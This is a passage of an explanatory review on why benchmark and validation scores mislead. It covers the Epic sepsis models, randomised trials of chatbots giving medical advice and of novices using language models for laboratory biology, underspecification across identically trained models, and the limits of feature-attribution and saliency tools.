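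Local tuning may help, but these studies do not show by how much, because none compared tuned and untuned copies of the model on the same patients. Dutta and colleagues' locally trained version had an AUROC of 0.84 per prediction, far above Tuttle and colleagues' 0.62. However, Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate AUROCs for each hour of the stay, which excludes any accuracy gained from predicting higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common. When AUROC was calculated per patient, the untuned model's 0.86 was within the range of the four tuned models. Tuning the threshold is easier to justify, because the score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alarms.

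### Epic's other models

Version 1 was not typical of everything Epic sold. Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 studies that had tested Epic's tools in hospitals and clinics.

| What the tool predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in outside studies | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
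| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |

The Deterioration Index, which predicts transfers to intensive care and deaths, performed almost exactly as Epic reported, although AUROCs at individual sites ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. For other tools, some of the larger gaps between Epic's figures and the study results are partly due to which patients were studied. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life tool included only people with cancer, whose risks are more alike, and found AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73. The third studied older adults in general and found 0.82, and its gap from Epic's figure was about half that of the pooled result. Patel and colleagues also count the readmission tool among those that fell short of Epic's range, but the top of its confidence interval, 0.73, is the bottom of Epic's range.

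A hospital that trusted Epic's figures would thus have been right about some tools and badly wrong about others, and it could not have told which from the figures alone. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently at first, recording its scores without showing them to staff. Mass General Brigham did this with version 2 for five and a half months before deciding whether to use it.

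### Benefit to patients and continued use of version 1

Accurate alerts help patients only if they lead to better care, and there is little evidence on whether they do. Dutta and colleagues know of one study that suggests better outcomes with the Epic model. Cull and colleagues compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced version 1's alerts, and found that the odds of dying in hospital with sepsis fell by 44%. But alerts can lead doctors to diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if the alerts save nobody. Suppose 20 of 100 sepsis patients die one year. If doctors diagnose 100 similar patients the next year, of whom 20 die, plus 50 mild cases, of whom one dies, the death rate falls from 20% to 14%.

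Version 1 remained in use long after the Michigan results appeared in June 2021. The Houston hospitals started using it in December 2022, a month after Epic released version 2. In May 2025, Epic counted 125 organisations on version 1 and 78 on version 2. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for tuning, which may be an obstacle for smaller hospitals. A hospital with 10,000 encounters a year would need three and a half years of records.

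## Language models in the hands of untrained users: two randomised trials

A randomised trial can show directly whether a tool improves what people do. Researchers choose at random who gets the tool, then compare those people with the rest. In February 2026, two groups published such trials of language models. In one, members of the public used chatbots to judge medical symptoms. In the other, novices used language models while teaching themselves laboratory work. Language models had scored very well on tests in both fields, but the people who used them did not do better on the main outcome in either trial.

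### Chatbots and medical symptoms

Bean, Payne and colleagues released the medical trial as a preprint in 2025, and Nature Medicine published it as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Doctors helped them write ten scenarios, from a common cold to a life-threatening brain bleed, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Study* (2026). The 1,298 participants, all in Britain, had to say which condition might explain the symptoms and what to do next, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source, according to 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*.

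Given the full scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at either task, and mindbodygreen's *Millions Turn to AI for Health Advice* reports that the control group identified the condition more often.

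With users involved, accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points on the first question but only 12 on the second, because the models were already poor at choosing an action on their own. A buyer who knew only that a model could diagnose 95% of cases would therefore have overestimated its advice on what to do, even without users.

### Where the right answers were lost

The researchers studied about 30 of the conversations in detail. About half of the mistakes seemed to come from the users, according to *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a New York Times article republished by CNA. One participant told a model about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but did not say where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, though the scenario described gallstones.

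The models made mistakes too. One gave a participant an emergency phone number with too few digits. Two participants with the same scenario, a bleed on the brain, mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The one who described the "worst headache ever" was correctly told to go to hospital, but the one who described a "terrible" headache was told to lie down in a dark room. Bean thinks such small differences in wording matter a great deal. This pair of conversations is weak evidence for that, because a chatbot can also give different answers to the same message.

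Even when the models gave good answers, users' final decisions did not always reflect them. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that the models often mixed good and bad suggestions, which users struggled to tell apart. Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* reports that some users misunderstood or ignored the advice.

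*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used the trial's data to estimate how much accuracy was lost at each stage.

| Who describes the symptoms | Form | Who gives the final answer | Correct condition | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | One message | Model | 95% | |
| Patients | One message | Model | 83% | 12 points |
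| Patients | Conversation | Model | 64% | 19 points |
| Patients | Conversation | Patient | 34% | 30 points |

The first two drops total 31 points, about the same as the third, which is 30. The third is proportionally the largest, because participants gave the right condition only about half as often as the models did (34/64, or 53%). If that ratio held, participants would reach only 53% accuracy even with a model that named the right condition in every conversation. These figures are rough, because the size of each drop can depend on the order in which the analyst changes the conditions, as Raman and colleagues acknowledge, and the third drop is whatever remained after the first two steps.

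### Why earlier tests missed the problem

The writer of a medical exam question knows the diagnosis and has already decided which facts matter, which is a large part of a doctor's skill. The exam therefore has good construct validity as a test of medical knowledge but poor validity as a test of how well a model can help a patient. A patient with gallstones, for example, may not know that the location of the pain matters, and an exam does not test whether the model would ask about it.

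Developers also test chatbots on simulated patients, which are usually other language models. These tests can show whether a chatbot asks poor questions. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), trainee doctors and language models questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The doctors reached the right diagnosis in 48% of cases and the models in about 27%. The doctors asked questions that helped distinguish one illness from another, while the models asked general questions and were easily misled by patients who were confused or hard to understand.

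But simulated patients tend to be too much alike. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares simulated psychiatric patients with real people who had the same total score on a questionnaire. Across 17 models, the simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less than the real people's. On most questionnaires, the simulated patients reported nearly every symptom at a middling level. Of two real people with the same total, one might have severe insomnia and no loss of appetite, and the other the reverse. Changing the prompt or using a larger model reduced this problem but did not remove it.

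A chatbot that does well with average patients may therefore fail with a patient who mentions only one symptom. A test that ends with the chatbot's diagnosis also leaves out the last step, in which the patient has to pick one of several suggestions and act on it.

### Novices in a laboratory

AI companies and governments worry that language models could help untrained people acquire dangerous biological skills, partly because the models have beaten experts on biology benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models help novices with practical work. People can be overconfident in either direction, by inferring from the benchmarks that the danger is large or by inferring that it is small from one trial in which the models helped little.

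The trial had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers first gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, then assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing a core sequence of three tasks.

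Four of the 77 participants with models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Two more completions in the first group would have given it the higher rate. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with models cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times the rate without them.

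The trial was uninformative on this point because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Doubling the odds of completion would raise the observed rate of 6.6% to about 12.4%, and the researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. Pooling adds information because some tasks had many successes. For example, 68.8% of participants with language models completed one of the core tasks, compared with 55.3% of those without. The pooled estimate is that access to language models makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of people would complete a task without a language model,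 the best guess is that 28% would complete it with one, but the interval runs from 15% to 52%.

The researchers estimated an 85.5% probability of some benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned one. Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. These are not 21 independent results, because anyone who reaches a late step of a task has already passed the earlier ones. A modest benefit is more likely than none, but the trial cannot rule out either.

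### What people expected of the models

Before the results were known, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of participants without models and 27% of those with them would complete the core sequence. This is one of the few direct measurements of what informed people believed before a test. Five of the 76 participants without models completed the sequence, which could be chance if the true rate was 12%. Four of the 77 with models did, which is very unlikely if the true rate was 27%, because that rate would have produced about 21 completions. The forecasters clearly expected too much of people with models. They may have been wrong mainly about how hard the work was, since their predicted ratio of 2.25 between the two rates is inside the trial's interval, though near its upper end.

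Using the models lowered people's opinion of them. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single language model.

Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. On one task, the models often gave incorrect details. Some skills may also be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. The participants may also have been poor at using the models, and might have done better with more than four hours of training. But those who used the models more did not succeed more often on the one task where the researchers could check this.

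In both trials, treating the benchmark scores as predictions of how users would perform meant assuming that people give the model all the information it needs and then act correctly on a good answer. The novices also had to physically carry out the advice.

### Trials with better results

Models from the same period helped novices far more when the task was to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for some problems. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63–6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, the novices with models also beat experts who had none.

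The models alone often did better still, so users lost some of the models' accuracy here too. They probably lost less because the model's output could serve as the finished answer. The study has weaknesses that may exaggerate the gain. Ten participants alternated between working with and without models in a fixed rather than random order, a few found benchmark questions posted online, and the experts had at most 30 minutes per question. But these faults alone are unlikely to explain an effect of this size. Together with the laboratory trial, the study suggests that a good benchmark score is a better sign that a model will help people with written problems than with practical ones.

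Chatbots can also be designed to lose less information. *SymptomAI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people were randomly assigned to one of five versions of a chatbot for everyday symptoms. In one version, the user led the conversation. The other four asked follow-up questions before giving possible diagnoses, and they did better (p < 0.001). A fixed list of questions from medical training worked about as well as letting the model choose its own. These results support Bean's argument that models, and not just patients, should be responsible for finding out what matters. But every participant used a version of the chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether people decide better with it than without it.

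Professional training does not guarantee a benefit either. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in Kenya, where researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a language model and followed 9,691 patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the model and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. With so few failures in either group, a small benefit would be hard to detect.

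Raman and colleagues also describe a trial by Abaluck and colleagues (2026), in which health workers preferred the notes they had written with a model's help. But the model did not improve their decisions about which patients to test. A hospital that relied only on staff opinion would have judged the tool a success.

### Whether newer models would do better

OpenAI told the New York Times that it had phased out the model in the Oxford trial, and that its current models answer health questions much better and are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. It is reasonable to doubt that the trial's figure of 34.5% still applies, and asking more follow-up questions addresses a cause of failure that the researchers found. But OpenAI cited internal data about the models' answers, and the trial had shown that good answers can leave users no better off.

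Tests of newer systems have so far had mixed results. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. In a test of 60 written cases, described in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. That figure comes from only four cases, according to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). The researchers presented each case in 16 versions, so the 52% is about 33 of 64 answers, and a different choice of four emergencies could have changed it greatly.

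*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* also reports that six newer models gave an acceptable recommendation for 81.8% of the 60 cases. The figure was 78.7% when the cases were rewritten in natural language with no fixed answer format. The overall difference is small, but natural wording made the models more likely to underestimate the urgency of cases with few details. Patients who leave out symptoms would create such cases.

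None of these tests of newer models involved patients. They show that the models have improved at written cases, which they already handled well in the Oxford trial. A new trial with a control group would be needed to find out whether accuracy now drops less when untrained people use the models.

The trial may also have been too pessimistic. Ethan Goh, a researcher at Stanford University, points out that the participants were asking about invented illnesses. A person in real pain knows where it hurts and can answer questions that a scenario does not cover.

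### Proposals for stating the assumptions

Raman and colleagues propose that the makers of a benchmark publish a BenchmarkCard, a form that states how the test differs from possible uses. Anyone planning to use a model then checks which of the conditions hold in their own setting. Their card for the Oxford scenarios includes these points:

| Question | Answer for the test | Does it hold for patients at home? |
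|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the questions? | Experienced doctors | No, patients write their own |
| Is the information complete? | Yes | Only partly, since patients leave things out |
| Is there only one message? | Yes | No, patients have a conversation |
| Who makes the final decision? | The model | No, the patient does |

They recommend testing the assumptions in stages. Developers first collect a small sample of real conversations to see how much accuracy the model loses, and fix the largest causes. This is cheap, and in the Oxford case it would have revealed about half of the loss. Developers then study what users do with the answers, if necessary in a randomised trial. This stage is expensive, but no benchmark can replace it, because benchmarks do not record what people did afterwards.

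Nobody has yet tested whether these cards change anyone's decisions. Raman and colleagues filled in their example after the trial had shown where the problems were, as Kapoor and Narayanan did with their sheets for the civil war papers. A developer who had not seen the trial might have thought patients' messages were complete enough. Raman and colleagues also treat coding tests as a good representation of real use, but the project maintainers METR recruited would have rejected about half of the patches that passed.

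*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes measuring success instead by a system's utility, defined as how much better a person can reach a goal after using the system than before or without it. On this definition, a chatbot that diagnoses 95% of cases alone has no utility if people using it do no better than people using a search engine. The definition also separates help in the moment from learning, since a student who writes better programs with a model's help may later be no better, or even worse, when working alone.

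They base their argument on 28 cases in education, healthcare, software engineering and law, and identify three recurring failures. Evaluators measure what is convenient instead of what matters, such as whether a legal citation is fluent rather than whether the cited case exists. Evaluators also measure performance once, while people are using the system, and treat the result as a lasting skill. Finally, they report averages that hide poor results for particular groups. To avoid these failures, evaluators would first list who will use a system and for what, then choose measures for each group, work out how the system could change what people do, and follow those people over time.

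The cases show that such failures occur in many fields, but not how often, because the collection consists of examples of failure. Although the paper is about generative AI, several of the cases are not, including the Epic Sepsis Model and a COVID-19 image classifier. Among other tools, Mondal and Bhardwaj recommend simulated users, which would make their method cheaper. But if those users are as uniform as the simulated psychiatric patients, the method will miss the differences between people that it is meant to reveal.

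## Models that score alike and the tools used to explain them

A company that has checked how a benchmark differs from its own setting may still have to choose among models with the same score. Practitioners often treat such models as interchangeable, but they can behave very differently when conditions change. This is because of underspecification, which means that the training data provide no basis for picking the model that will work best in use.

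A hypothetical factory estimates the temperature of a furnace from two sensors, A and B. Its engineers scale the temperature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The model multiplies each reading by a weight and adds the results. During training both sensors are accurate, so their readings are identical, and any two weights that add up to 1 give a perfect estimate. Later, sensor B breaks and gives random readings, also with an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

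If w is the weight on sensor B, the model's estimate is now wrong by w × (B − A). The squared difference between two independent readings with a variance of 1 averages 2, so the average squared error is 2w².

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Squared error while both sensors work | Squared error after B breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Always guessing the average temperature would give an error of 1, so after the breakdown the factory would be better off without the third model. A larger test set would not reveal this, because all three models are perfect as long as both sensors work.

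The starting values determine which model the factory gets. Training usually changes the weights in small steps, each of which reduces the error. Since the two sensors give identical readings, every step changes both weights by the same amount. Starting values of 0.5 and −0.5 end as 1 and 0, while −0.5 and 0.5 end as 0 and 1. Programmers normally use random starting values, so how well the model will cope with a broken sensor depends on chance.

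### Copies that differ only by chance

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues looked for this problem in real systems. They trained the same model several times on the same data, usually changing only the random seed, a number that determines the software's random choices. After confirming that the copies scored alike on the ordinary test set, they ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness.

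Comparing copies of a model helps to distinguish underspecification from shortcuts like those in the COVID-19 datasets. Training on those datasets was bound to favour the X-ray markers, so every copy would tend to have the same defect. If the copies have different defects, the data did not determine which defect a copy would learn, and the developer can look for a better model without giving up any accuracy on the ordinary test.

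For image recognition, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet model, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger model first trained on another set of images. The table gives the copies' average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
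| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Familiar objects in varied settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies would be about half a point apart on ordinary images and 11 points apart on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary images barely predicted its score on damaged ones. Rankings on ImageNet have carried over well to new images when the models differed in design, but these copies were too similar to tell apart by their scores on ordinary images.

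Most of the loss, however, was common to all copies. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50 copy's accuracy by 56 points, and the best of the 50 would still label only about 25% of those images correctly. Choosing the best copy therefore would not make up for a model's weakness on damaged images. On ObjectNet the copies' scores were nearly the same, but two ResNet-50 copies gave different labels to 51% of the images on average, compared with 16% of ordinary images.

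### Medical models and language models

The medical results support the same conclusion, though some are stronger than others. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The copies' AUROCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. Scores on small sets vary more by chance, and there were only 287 such photographs, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary set. A statistical test that allowed for this suggested that chance was not the whole explanation (p = 0.007). Two of the copies also gave similarly calibrated probabilities for the four familiar camera types but clearly different ones for the new type. If a clinic switched to a new type of camera, the same risk estimate could therefore correspond to a different actual rate of disease than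 before, while an identically trained copy at another clinic might be unaffected by the same switch.

The evidence from a model for skin conditions is weaker. Ten copies of the model varied in accuracy within groups of patients sorted by skin type, but the variation was larger than chance would easily explain in only one of the four groups tested (p = 0.03). Four independent tests would produce at least one result this strong by chance about 11% of the time. The researchers describe these results as exploratory.

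For a third medical example, the researchers trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using five random seeds with each of three types of network. The data came from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. All 15 versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. The researchers then shifted the test records to a different time of day and deleted blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The scores fell and spread further apart. Two versions that differed only in their seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients and at different times.

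Hospital staff decide when to take blood and which tests to order, so a model that relies on these patterns partly follows the staff's judgement, as the first Epic Sepsis Model did when it used antibiotic orders. The patterns may also differ at another hospital. They do carry some medical information, since kidney function varies over the day and other blood tests reveal something about the patient. But in a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time of day scored just as well on the ordinary test.

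The problem also affects language models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Their accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%. The researchers also measured how far each version relied on gender stereotypes about jobs, by correlating its gender associations for occupations with the actual share of women in each. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. An earlier study had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across entirely different types of model, so a researcher who compared one copy of each type might have mistaken chance variation for an effect of design.

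These experiments probably understate the problem because the random seed is only one of many arbitrary choices developers make. Others include how fast the model learns and in what form the data is stored. D'Amour and colleagues recommend writing stress tests for the intended use and checking that the results are stable. In their language experiments, a version's score on one stress test did little to predict its score on most others, so a single test is not enough.

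Training several copies of a model to compare them can be too expensive for small companies. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 practitioners, mostly at startups and other organisations with limited resources. Only the company most like a large technology firm trained several copies and used the best. A startup that analysed videos of dogs retrained its model whenever it had new data, and performance sometimes dropped unpredictably. Its director of engineering knew that training several copies might help, but the company could not afford it.

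### How feature attribution works

Explanation tools are meant to show what a model relies on, which an ordinary test score does not show. Many use feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it contributed to a prediction.

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. In the furnace example, raising the reading of sensor B by 0.1 raises the estimate by 0, 0.05 or 0.1, depending on the model. The gradient for B is therefore 0, 0.5 or 1, the same as its weight. Although the three models had identical test scores, an engineer could tell them apart by their gradients while both sensors still worked.

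An image model has a gradient for every pixel, and a saliency map shows these gradients as bright and dark areas. Some methods multiply each gradient by the pixel's value. The integrated gradients method adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation traces the output back through the network and discards negative values at each layer, which tends to produce sharp pictures.

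SHAP, a popular tool for tables of data, divides the credit for a prediction among the features. Suppose a model gives the average person a 24% chance of earning a high income. For one woman, it predicts 34% from her age alone, 44% from her education alone, and 64% from both. Her age adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes after her education, so its credit is the average, 15. Her education adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes after her age, so its credit is 25. The credits add up to the 40 points between her prediction and the average person's.

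Other models need no separate explanation. A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up one curve for each feature, so a data scientist can read, for example, the effect of age from its curve.

### Data scientists and planted faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether such tools help data scientists find faults. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then gave 11 others a 1994 US census dataset with four planted faults, a model trained to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and either SHAP or a tool for displaying GAMs.

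| Fault | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values filled in badly | Gave 10% of high earners the average age, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Used three names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours as 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |

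Participants found 11 of a possible 44 faults, or 25%, although the researchers asked them directly about each affected feature. The researchers also scored generously, counting any sign of confusion or suspicion, or a request for more testing, as noticing the fault. Participants did better on two broader questions. Ten of the 11 participants doubted whether a model trained on 1994 data should be used today, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified people were too few to show how to improve the model.

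The fault in the age data was a form of leakage, because the researchers had filled in values according to the outcome. The model learned that people aged exactly 38 were unusually likely to be rich, which would have raised its score on a test set with the same fault. The displays correctly showed a spike at 38. One participant commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared average ages, found that they agreed with SHAP, and gave the highest possible confidence rating.

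On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the displays at 5.6 out of 7 and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. Several trusted the tools partly because they were public and widely used. But two largely stopped relying on the tools because the displays were less clear or informative than they had expected.

Kaur and colleagues then used the same data and models to survey 197 people with machine learning experience. They randomly assigned 100 to see the real displays and 97 to see displays with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the false displays had less confidence in the model, so they did not ignore the content entirely. But they were not significantly less likely to consider the explanations reasonable or the model ready for use, and no more likely to express suspicion.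 With about 100 people per group, the survey could have missed a modest difference.

Overall, about two-thirds rated the model closer to ready than not, while 18.3% gave it a low rating for readiness and 14.2% were neutral. Many based their ratings on intuition or on the displays looking sensible. Only 5.6% could accurately explain the score shown in explanations of single predictions, and 1.9% could do so for the other two kinds of display. About half did not understand the scores at all, and often mistook them for the model's predictions or the correct answers.

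People who used the GAM display read it more accurately than those who used SHAP, and found it less tiring. But explanations that are easy to understand can also mislead. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) asked 200 online participants what they could and could not conclude from four types of accurate explanation of simple models. Participants most often drew unsupported conclusions from the types they understood best, such as lists of important features. Those who did so tended to be overconfident.

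Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. She may conclude that income matters most to the model. The explanation does not support this, because a small change in her debts might have had the same effect. Xuan and colleagues studied this kind of mistake in members of the public, so their result may not apply to data scientists. But the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study also credited the tools with abilities they lacked, such as checking automatically for unfair outcomes.

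### Saliency maps from untrained models

A person who reads a display correctly can still be misled if the tool does not reflect the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this problem. In the first, they replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, until nothing the model had learned was left. A saliency map that shows what the model has learned should change greatly. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new model, which had to memorise the meaningless labels. If a map depends on the relation between images and labels, the new model's map should differ from the original's.

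The researchers tested an ImageNet model and several smaller ones that recognise handwritten digits and clothing. Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, a method that uses the network's last convolutional layer to mark broad areas of an image. Guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, produced almost the same maps however many layers the researchers randomised. In the ImageNet example, the maps still showed a bird when the model could no longer recognise one. After the researchers shuffled the labels, the guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still highlighted most of a digit.

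Integrated gradients and the method that multiplies gradients by pixel values gave mixed results. When the researchers randomised the top layers, the maps almost immediately stopped matching the originals in which pixels counted for or against the prediction. But when the researchers displayed only the size of each value, without its sign, the maps still looked much like the originals.

Suppose four neighbouring pixels in an image of a digit have values of 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8, where the zeros are black background and the other two pixels belong to the digit. Multiplying them by random gradients of 0.5, −1.2, −0.3 and 0.7 gives 0, 0, −0.27 and 0.56. Only the digit's pixels are nonzero, so the digit is visible in the result even though the gradients contain no information.

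Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason. Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any model. People look at the outlines of objects too, so they can easily believe that such a map shows the model's reasoning. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, notes that the methods that failed had done well on other common measures of explanation quality. Researchers had therefore been judging explanations by scores that, like some benchmarks, did not measure what people cared about.

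*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that guided backpropagation's failure depends on the test images. In a picture of one bird against an empty sky, almost all the edges belong to the bird, so a trained and an untrained model may both produce a map of the bird. The 2021 study used images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained models to recognise one or the other. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed this version of the test, because their maps highlighted the object each model had learned to recognise and looked different from the map of an untrained model.

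The two results are compatible, because a map can depend on the model when an image contains several objects and still reveal nothing about the model when there is only one. A map that covers the only object in an image is therefore weak evidence that the model works properly.

Passing the tests is also weaker evidence than it may appear. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to a new model designed to explain its own predictions. Randomising the weights changed the maps considerably, and the paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But the test shows only that the map depends on the weights, and a method that computed a meaningless pattern from the weights would pass too. The two-object images provide stronger evidence because the researchers knew which object determined the label, whereas ordinary photographs have no known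 correct map for comparison.

### Practitioners who accept opaque models

Practitioners often call a model a black box if they can see its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other. Many of the people Hopkins and Booth interviewed did not mind this, particularly when they thought mistakes would do little harm. Several believed they could understand a model well enough by trying different inputs and looking at the outputs. They were more optimistic than the practitioners in earlier research, who wanted proper explanations.

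Probing sometimes exposed problems. One company adjusted its shopping recommendations to attract more clicks. When staff looked at the recommendations, they found that the model had begun to suggest blurry pictures and "weird" content. It was optimizing for clicks, as the company had intended. Staff then introduced stricter checks.

An executive at a medical diagnostics startup was more confident than the evidence justified, arguing that the company was protected from hidden weaknesses because its training and test images came from the same devices and its work with insurers was making the data more representative. Using the same devices makes the test score a fair estimate of performance on those devices, but the retina models' results with an unfamiliar camera suggest that the score gives little information about performance on others.

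The executive also thought explanations were unnecessary because the product only assisted the person making the diagnosis. Four other interviewees expected people to catch a model's mistakes or stop using it. Hopkins and Booth found this troubling because earlier studies had shown that people tend to follow a model's advice even when they would have done better alone.

Four interviewees were deeply worried about opaque models, and one company had stopped using other firms' models because it could not inspect them when something went wrong. Explanation tools had not solved the problem for those who tried them. A consulting company used Shapley values, the method behind SHAP, to increase customers' trust, but found that customers did not know how to interpret them. Trust gained this way has little to do with whether the model is trustworthy. The researchers interviewed a small group, recruited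 largely through their own contacts, so the interviews show the range of opinions but not how common each one is.

### Whether better understanding would reduce overconfidence

Kaur and colleagues' survey provides the most direct evidence that weak understanding sustains overconfidence. Respondents were more willing to deploy the faulty model if they read the displays less accurately, had less experience of machine learning, or considered the explanations reasonable.

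These correlations do not establish the cause, and some are weak. Experience correlated at −0.17 with confidence in the explanations and −0.27 with confidence in the model, so it accounts for about 3% and 7% of the variation. Experienced people may be more cautious because they have seen models fail, whether or not they understand the displays. Participants who were more confident that they understood the displays also tended to read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49), so they had some insight into their own understanding.

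The study also had no group that worked without an explanation tool. It shows that people can look at a display of a fault and still trust the model, but they might have trusted it just as much without the display. The 11 participants in the first part trusted the tools about as much after using them as before.

Understanding better how a model works would not always be enough. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict the pressure in a person's eye from genetic variants. Neighbouring variants often occur together, so a model can use one in place of another. The models' performance was about equal on British participants in a large health study but varied far more on non-British participants. Performance in one group barely predicted performance in the other, with a correlation of 0.135.

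Practitioners can understand every calculation in a model and still expect too much of it. Anyone can read the weights of a linear model, but the weights do not show which genetic variants affect eye pressure and which merely occur alongside those that do. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know something about genetics or have data from other populations. The first Epic Sepsis Model was a logistic regression, also a simple model, and its problems came largely from its label and its predictors.

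### Trust based on testing

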